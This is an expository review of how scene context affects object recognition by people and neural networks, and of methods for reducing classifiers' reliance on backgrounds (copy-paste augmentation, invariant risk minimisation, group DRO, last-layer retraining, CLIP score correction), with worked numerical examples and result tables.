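Some objects are too small or blurred to identify without their surroundings. Parikh, Zitnick and Chen (2011) tested people on low-resolution images. People who saw only an object's surroundings identified it about as accurately as people who saw only the object, and people could recognise objects quite reliably when they saw them in context.

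*Putting visual object recognition in context* (2019) found that an object's surroundings helped people recognize it even when the surroundings were blurred. Blurring the object changed fewer pixels than blurring its surroundings, but it harmed recognition more, except for the smallest objects tested.

### People and models on the same pictures

*When Pigs Fly* (Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared people and models on images from that earlier study, which show objects from 55 categories at four sizes. Some objects were in their original photographs, some had minimal surroundings, and others were pasted into a new scene that either suited the object or didn't. People saw each image for a fifth of a second and typed one word. CRTNet, the paper's own network for combining object and context, chose from a fixed list of categories.

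The table shows the percentage of correct answers and a break-even point calculated from those percentages. If, compared with minimal surroundings, the original scene raises accuracy by g points and the wrong scene lowers it by l points, using the scene improves overall accuracy when the share of objects in their usual scenes is above l / (g + l). Sizes are in degrees of visual angle; a thumb at arm's length covers about two degrees.

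| Size of object | Viewer | Original scene | Minimal surroundings | Wrong scene | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1 | People | 56.0 | 10.1 | 5.9 | 8% |
| 0.5–1 | CRTNet | 50.2 | 17.4 | 10.6 | 17% |
| 1.75–2.25 | People | 66.8 | 38.9 | 22.3 | 37% |
| 1.75–2.25 | CRTNet | 78.4 | 56.7 | 41.2 | 42% |
| 3.5–4.5 | People | 78.9 | 62.0 | 38.8 | 58% |
| 3.5–4.5 | CRTNet | 91.5 | 76.6 | 51.1 | 63% |
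| 7–9 | People | 88.7 | 77.4 | 59.0 | 62% |
| 7–9 | CRTNet | 92.9 | 83.0 | 66.4 | 63% |

People could hardly recognise the smallest objects without the scene, so most of their correct answers depended on it, and a misleading scene could do little harm. Using the scene would improve overall accuracy even if nine in ten of these objects were out of place. For the largest objects, it improves accuracy only if more than about six in ten are where they belong.

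These break-even points are rough, and some are probably too high, because pasting an object into a new scene itself lowers accuracy. For the largest objects, even a suitable new scene lowered people's accuracy from 77.4% to 70.7%. It is fairer to compare a wrong scene with a suitable new one, since the researchers pasted the object into both. Compared with a suitable scene, the wrong one lowered people's accuracy by 12 to 27 percentage points, depending on the size of the object, and CRTNet's by 21 to 40. The wrong scene seems to have misled the network more, though the scores aren't strictly comparable because people could type any word.

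A network given little more than the object itself lost at most 7 points on the same comparison. But having so little of the scene lowered its accuracy on the original photographs, where it recognised only 13% of the smallest objects and 75% of the largest.

So misleading scenes clearly affect people, at least in a glimpse. People may do much better with more time. In the check on STRANGE-Bench, where people listed everything they could identify, unusual surrounding objects made almost no difference to how well they did.

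Bomatter and colleagues also made 15,773 images with a simulator of household rooms, in which they could make a mug float or put a microwave in a bathroom. When small objects were both floating and out of place, people recognized them much less accurately than when they were shown with no surroundings. Across twelve conditions, CRTNet's accuracy had a correlation of 0.89 with people's. A version of CRTNet that used only the object had the same correlation, so this result doesn't show that CRTNet weighs context as people do.

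### Weak evidence and strong evidence

The break-even points rise with object size because larger objects usually provide stronger evidence. Using the scene is therefore reasonable when the evidence from the object is weak, but it is a mistake to let the scene override strong evidence.

To see how much this matters, suppose that 80% of the cow and camel photographs are clear, with a shape cue that is right 99% of the time, and that the other 20% are blurred, with a shape cue that is right 70% of the time. These are the accuracies of three classifiers:

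| Animals in their usual scene | Always follows shape | Always follows the scene | Follows shape if clear, the scene if blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 93.2 | 95.0 | 98.2 |
| 70% | 93.2 | 70.0 | 93.2 |
| 50% | 93.2 | 50.0 | 89.2 |

The selective classifier is the best of the three when scenes are reliable, and it scores only four points below the shape classifier when scenes are useless. The argument against using scenes therefore applies more to the classifier in the middle column than to the selective one.

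CRTNet tries to be selective in this way. It makes one prediction from the object alone and another from the object and its context together. It also estimates, from the object's features, how much to trust the first:

final prediction = p × (object alone) + (1 − p) × (object with context)

Suppose the object alone suggests a cow with 95% probability, but with a beach around it the probability is only 10%. If p, the weight given to the object-only prediction, is 0.9, the final probability of a cow is 86.5%, and if p is 0.2 it is 27%. CRTNet lost accuracy when objects appeared in the wrong scenes, which suggests that p was often too low. Bomatter and colleagues trained it on COCO photographs, where the context is usually right, so training may have done little to teach it when to rely less on the context.

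Hiding the scene while keeping the object the same size can show which kind of mistake the model made. If the model then recognises the cow confidently, the beach had outweighed strong evidence from the cow itself. If it still can't recognise the cow, that evidence was weak and the scene had only decided an uncertain case. Cropping to the object is less reliable because it also enlarges the object, as it did in Borji's tests on ObjectNet.

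A model that never learnt what cows look like may get only weak evidence from a cow that is obvious to a person. Hiding the scene won't help such a model, which needs better object features. By contrast, in the found-but-lost errors that Bersch and colleagues identified, many patches had favoured the right category, so other evidence may have outweighed them.

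## What weakens the tie between object and scene?

Researchers can weaken the tie by changing the images a model learns from, changing how it learns, or adjusting its scores after training. The goal is a model that recognises a cow on a beach and still recognises cows in pastures. A smaller accuracy gap between usual and unusual scenes isn't enough, because a model that does badly in both also has a small gap.

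### Collecting different images

Torralba and Efros suggested reducing selection bias by gathering images from several search engines in several countries. They thought it might be even better to start with a large collection of unlabelled photographs and have crowd workers label them, so that the selection of cow images doesn't depend on a keyword search.

Finding photographs of objects outside their usual scenes takes a lot of labelling. Suppose one photograph in 500 shows a cow, and 3% of those cows stand on a beach. Workers would have to look at about 1.7 million photographs to find 100 cows on beaches, and the sample would still include only cows that somebody chose to photograph.

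Combining existing collections is cheaper, and Liu and He's networks had their lowest average loss when trained on an equal mixture of six web collections. But a mixture keeps any bias its collections share, so if 95% of the cows in each collection stand on grass, 95% of the cows in the mixture will too.

Adding negative examples from other datasets, such as pictures of empty water, makes the scene weaker evidence for a boat, but the training set still needs pictures of boats out of the water.

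Dataset builders could also discard the typical images and keep only the exceptions. Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* on twenty object-context pairs from COCO-Stuff, such as skis and person. When they removed the training images that showed both, average precision (AP) for objects without their context rose from 24.5 to 28.4, but AP for objects with their context fell from 66.2 to 28.7. Skis almost always appear with a person, so the network had very few images of skis left to learn from.

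### Pasting objects into new company

Editing can supply combinations of object and scene that are rare in photographs. In copy-and-paste augmentation, a program cuts objects out of some training images and pastes them into others. The version called Simple Copy-Paste uses objects from real photographs, and XPaste adds objects made by an image generator.

Gairola and colleagues added a rule called anchor-atypicality sampling, which favours objects that seldom appear together. In each training image, the category of the largest object is the anchor, a. The program then pastes in an object of category j with probability

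P(j | a) ∝ π(j) × exp(β × A(a, j)), where A(a, j) = (1 − NPMI(a, j)) / 2

Here π(j) is the same for every category, and the team set the sharpness β to 3.5. A is 0 for two categories that always appear together and 1 for two that never do. Suppose one possible partner has an NPMI of 0.45 with the anchor and another has −0.30. Their values of A are 0.275 and 0.65, so the program pastes the second exp(3.5 × 0.375) ≈ 3.7 times as often as the first. If β were 0, it would paste both equally often.

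The team used the rule late in training. They took a network that had already trained with pasting, continued its training on COCO plus a small number of generated scenes with unusual combinations, and averaged the new weights with the old ones. These are the F1 scores for the fine-tuned DINOv3 classifier:

| Training images | COCO, typical company | COCO, atypical company | Gap on COCO | Gap on STRANGE-Bench |
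|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8 | 74.3 | 5.5 | 22.2 |
| Mosaic (several images stitched together) | 71.0 | 67.0 | 4.0 | 6.7 |
| Simple Copy-Paste | 78.8 | 75.1 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| XPaste | 80.2 | 76.1 | 4.1 | −0.7 |
| XPaste with the new rule | 80.6 | 76.8 | 3.9 | −0.8 |

Mosaic narrowed the gap on COCO only by making the classifier worse at recognizing objects among both their usual and unusual neighbors. The new rule cut the gap from 5.5 to 3.9 points and raised both scores. But XPaste's ordinary pasting had already cut it to 4.1 without the rule, so ordinary pasting accounts for most of the improvement. One likely reason is that ordinary pasting ignores what is already in the image. It is as likely to put a toaster beside a giraffe as beside a microwave, which breaks up the usual combinations.

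The gap disappeared on STRANGE-Bench, but the added training scenes came from the same generator as the benchmark, with no images in common. XPaste closed the gap without those scenes, so they can't be the main reason it disappeared. But the generated objects that XPaste pastes in may also resemble the benchmark's generated pictures. Simple Copy-Paste, which uses only real objects, left a gap of 4.3 points.

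Gairola and colleagues also tested the networks on 3,234 benchmark images whose categories were absent from the added scenes. The new rule still gave the highest scores when objects appeared alongside others they don't usually appear with, so its benefit extended beyond the categories in the added scenes.

The benefit hardly carried over to real photographs from another dataset, Objects365. With partners ranked by that dataset's own counts, the DINOv3 gap was 7.9 points after ordinary training and 7.7 with the new rule. The gains were also smaller for detectors. At best, the gap for Co-DINO on COCO fell from 9.2 to 8.5 points.

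Pasting works less well when the network's features stay fixed. With a linear probe on DINOv3, it narrowed the COCO gap from 8.6 to about 6 points, but overall F1 fell by about two points. Pasting also requires outlines of the objects, and it changes which objects appear together more than it changes the scene, since a cow in a pasture is still in a pasture after a toaster is pasted beside it.

### Learning what different sources share

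Khosla and colleagues left the images alone and changed the training. In their 2012 method, the classifier for dataset i has the weights

wᵢ = w + Δᵢ

where w is common to all the datasets and Δᵢ is a correction for the bias of dataset i. Training reduces the errors that w makes on all the images and the errors that each wᵢ makes on its own dataset, while a penalty keeps the corrections small. With a very large penalty the corrections vanish, which amounts to pooling the datasets. To classify images from a new dataset, one uses w alone.

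The team trained on three datasets and tested on a fourth, using five categories including cars and dogs. On average, w raised AP by 2.8 points in classification and 0.7 in detection compared with simple pooling. Tommasi and her colleagues later found that this advantage usually disappeared with neural-network features.

The method also performed worse than dataset-specific classifiers on the datasets it was trained on. For cars, w had an average AP of 70.9 across those four datasets, compared with 74.3 for classifiers trained on each dataset alone.

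The method needs a record of which dataset each image came from, but no scene labels. Some corrections did reflect scenes, such as the one for SUN09 cars, which gave a lot of weight to the sky. But anything the datasets have in common stays in the shared weights w, so if boats are on water in every dataset, w can still rely on the water.

Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, also compares sources of images, known as environments. The network has to learn features for which the same final classifier is the best one in every environment. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives the objective, which in slightly simplified form is

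minimise Σₑ Lₑ(w ∘ φ), where w must be the best classifier for the features φ in every environment e

Here φ converts an image into features, w classifies the features, and Lₑ is the average loss in environment e.

Suppose that 95% of cows stand on pasture and 95% of camels on sand in one country, but only 80% of each do in another. By the log-odds calculation, the best weight for the scene is 2.94 in the first country and 1.39 in the second. No single weight is best in both, so the network has to leave the scene out of its features. If shape is right 90% of the time in both countries, its best weight is 2.20 in each, so the network can keep it. The network could also keep the scene if it were right 95% of the time in both countries.

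In practice, training may satisfy the condition only approximately. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) constructs, in a theoretical model, a classifier that nearly satisfies the condition and matches the ideal one on almost all the training images. But on images from a sufficiently different environment, it mostly behaves as if it had received ordinary training.

### Training for the worst group

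Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) uses scene labels directly. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) tested it on Waterbirds, a dataset they built by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. The 4,795 training images fall into four groups: 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land.

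After ordinary training, a ResNet-50 network classified 97.3% of test images correctly on average, but only 60.0% in the group where it did worst (its worst-group accuracy).

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, to which 56 waterbirds contribute very little. Group DRO minimises the largest of the groups' average losses instead:

minimise max over g of L_g

where L_g is the average loss in group g. If the loss is 0.1 for waterbirds on water and 0.9 for waterbirds on land, only an improvement on the second group lowers the objective.

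Large networks can make this objective ineffective by fitting every training image, including the 56 exceptions, which brings the loss close to zero in all four groups. Group DRO with standard settings reached a worst-group accuracy of 76.9%. It reached 84.6% when Sagawa and colleagues added a strong penalty on large weights, and 86.0% when they stopped training early. Either change keeps the network from fitting the training set perfectly.

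The same changes made ordinary training much worse, lowering worst-group accuracy to 21.3% and 6.7%. A network that can't fit every image can still have a low average loss if most of its errors are in the smallest groups.

Average accuracy fell from 97.3% with ordinary training at standard settings to 96.6% with the penalty and 93.2% with early stopping. The larger drawback is that group DRO requires a scene label for every training image, though not for the images the trained model later classifies.

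### Using features the network already has

Singh and colleagues wanted a network to recognise an object without its usual context but still use that context when present. Their method, feature splitting, randomly divides the network's final features into two halves. When a training image shows an object without its usual context, the method replaces the second half with its recent average, so the network can learn only through the first half. On all other images, the method uses both halves.

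Images of an object without its usual context are rare, so the method also gives them more weight in training. The weight is the square root of the ratio of images with the context to images without it. For skis and people, the weight is about 8.7.

Feature splitting raised AP for objects without their context from 24.5 to 28.8, while AP for objects with their context barely changed, from 66.2 to 66.0. The team also tested the network on UnRel, a set of photographs of unusual situations such as a dog riding a bike. AP on this set rose from 42.0 to 52.1, but only three categories could be compared. The method doesn't need separate scene labels, but the context must be one of the labelled categories, as person and road are in COCO-Stuff.

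The method was less reliable for attributes of animals, such as "spots" and "long legs". Singh and colleagues reported an average gain of 1.4 points for attributes without their usual context. When Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment, the score fell for at least ten of the twenty attribute pairs.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested whether networks trained on the Waterbirds dataset had learnt to recognise the birds. Their network had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the usual test images, but 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained only on birds against grey scored 95.5%. The first network had therefore learnt nearly everything it needed to recognise the birds, but its last layer gave the background too much weight.

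Researchers retrained only the last layer of a network, using a small set of images with equal numbers from each group. This takes little computing and requires scene labels only for the small set.

The approach can't help if the earlier layers haven't learnt to recognise the object. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated experiments in which Shah and colleagues stacked a digit on top of a photograph. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, the features contained nearly all the information needed to classify the photograph, but they contained much less when the digit always matched.

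In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined last-layer retraining on medical data. They found that it could improve worst-group accuracy, but that the networks remained susceptible to shortcuts.

### Is ordinary training hard to beat?

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a collection of seven datasets that each contain images from several sources, or domains. It compared nine standard training methods under equal conditions, testing how well they worked on images unlike those seen in training. Ordinary training, carefully implemented, matched the best results on all seven datasets.

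Earlier comparisons had used different networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings. Picking the penalty that works best on the new domain uses information that would not be available in practice. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests another reason for the disappointing results. Adding a penalty can raise the error on the training domains, which may then raise it on new ones.

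Ordinary training is easier to beat when the dataset has a known shortcut and the method can use scene labels. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, compared several methods using the same kind of network. UrbanCars has two shortcuts, the background and a second object. Spawrious ties categories to locations, either one to one or several to several. One of the methods, Just Train Twice, trains a second network with extra weight on the images that the first got wrong. These are the worst-group accuracies:

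| Method | Scene labels needed | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | Spawrious, one to one | Spawrious, several to several |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 74.1 | 20.0 | 55.1 | 34.1 |
| Just Train Twice | to choose settings | 80.6 | 71.2 | 53.7 | 26.6 |
| Group DRO | for every training image | 86.3 | 80.5 | 80.1 | 40.2 |
| Last-layer retraining | for a small balanced set | 92.2 | 86.9 | 71.9 | 44.1 |
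| Training on generated edits | none | 80.0 | 72.0 | 73.2 | 46.5 |
| Training on exact edits | none | 94.0 | 94.1 | – | – |

Group DRO and last-layer retraining both beat ordinary training on all four tests, but neither consistently beat the other. Exact edits, which swap the background or the second object and leave the rest of the image unchanged, did best where Alavi could make them. They are possible only when the separate parts of the image are available.

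For ordinary photographs, an image generator has to make the edits. In Alavi's experiments, the generator rarely damaged the object but often failed to change the scene. Only 14 to 43% of the edits that passed an automatic check had changed the type of background.

Last-layer retraining did badly in another of Alavi's tests, which used photographs of cats and dogs. Alavi added four artificial cues to each photograph, such as a colour tint and a border, and each cue matched the label 95% of the time. The network had not been pretrained on ImageNet. Retraining its last layer gave a worst-group accuracy of 43.6%, compared with 70.9% for a network trained on images in which all four cues were random. This suggests that the first network had learnt too little about the animals themselves for a retrained last layer to classify them well.

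These benchmarks are simpler than most real photographs. In Waterbirds, labeling the background "land" or "water" captures the whole shortcut, but no such label would cover everything about a pasture that helps a network predict a cow.

It is also hard to tell how much the methods would help models trained first on a huge general dataset and then on a smaller one. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, lists this as an open problem and notes that researchers rarely compare their methods with similar ones.

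### Correcting the scores of a trained model

Retraining is impractical for most users of CLIP, which was trained on hundreds of millions of images. In October 2025, Peng and colleagues published a method that changes only how CLIP's features are used to make a prediction.

CLIP divides an image into patches. The method estimates how much each patch resembles one of the possible categories and treats whatever resembles none of them as background. It then calculates separate features for the object and the background, and corrects the score of each category:

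corrected score = score of the whole image − λ × score of the background alone

Suppose a picture of a landbird in front of water scores 8 for "waterbird" and 7 for "landbird", while the background alone scores 5 and 2. If λ is 0.5, subtracting half of each background score gives 5.5 and 6, so the answer changes to "landbird".

The method also combines the object's features with those of other scenes, corrects the scores of these combinations in the same way, and averages the corrected scores. The other scenes can come from a scene dataset, other images being classified at the same time, or written descriptions.

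On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy for a large CLIP model rose from 52.5% to between 80.8% and 85.7%, depending on where the other scenes came from. Average accuracy rose from 75.7% to about 91%. The gain was smaller on UrbanCars, where Peng and colleagues used a smaller model: accuracy on images with a misleading background rose from 37.2% to at most 48.0%.

The method needs no scene labels, but the best source of other scenes differed between CLIP models, and a user without labelled examples of unusual scenes would have trouble choosing a source. The method could also fail where it is most needed. If CLIP barely recognises a small or half-hidden cow, the method may count the cow's patches as background and subtract evidence it should keep.

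### Losing useful evidence

When a model stops using the scene, it loses whatever the scene contributed to its correct answers. In one comparison, Singh and colleagues gave ten times the usual weight to training images that showed an object without its context. AP for such images rose from 24.5 to 30.4, a larger gain than feature splitting produced, but AP for objects with their context fell from 66.2 to 60.8.

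Ignoring cues other than the object can reduce accuracy much more when the object is hard to recognise. In Alavi's test with cats and dogs, ordinary training gave 99.2% accuracy on new images in which the artificial cues were as reliable as before. A network that used only the animals would get about 73% right. A network with better object features loses less accuracy when it gives up the other cues.

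Suppressing one shortcut can also increase errors caused by another. Alavi reports that Zhiheng Li and colleagues documented this in 2023 and named it after the game Whac-a-Mole. In Alavi's comparison on the UrbanCars dataset, the training method Just Train Twice removed the accuracy gap caused by misleading backgrounds but widened the gap caused by misleading second objects to 16.4 points.

Training a network to ignore one shortcut can make another cause more errors, even if the network relies on the other no more than before. In Alavi's simplified model, the evidence from each cue adds up, as in the example of cows and camels. Suppose a car's shape contributes 2 towards the right answer, a misleading background subtracts 3, and a helpful second object adds 1.5. The total is 0.5, so the answer is right. If training removes the network's reliance on the second object, the total becomes −1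 and the answer is wrong.

In the worst case, both cues are misleading and the total is 2 − 3 − 1.5 = −2.5. It rises to −1 if the network stops using the second object, and to 2 if the network ignores both cues.

Alavi found the same pattern in a version of Waterbirds with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. When training removed the model's reliance on the watermark, accuracy on images where only the background was misleading fell from 91.9% to 86.2%. But worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 85.8%, and to 98.2% when training addressed both shortcuts.

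Pasting objects beside others they rarely appear with could have a similar side effect, making a network more dependent on the background. Gairola and colleagues' single-object scenes offer a partial check, because only the background differs between the typical and atypical versions. With XPaste and the new rule, Co-DINO's gap between the two versions fell from 2.9 points to zero. Grounding DINO's gap rose from −0.1 to 0.9 points, too small a change to show that it had become more dependent on the background.
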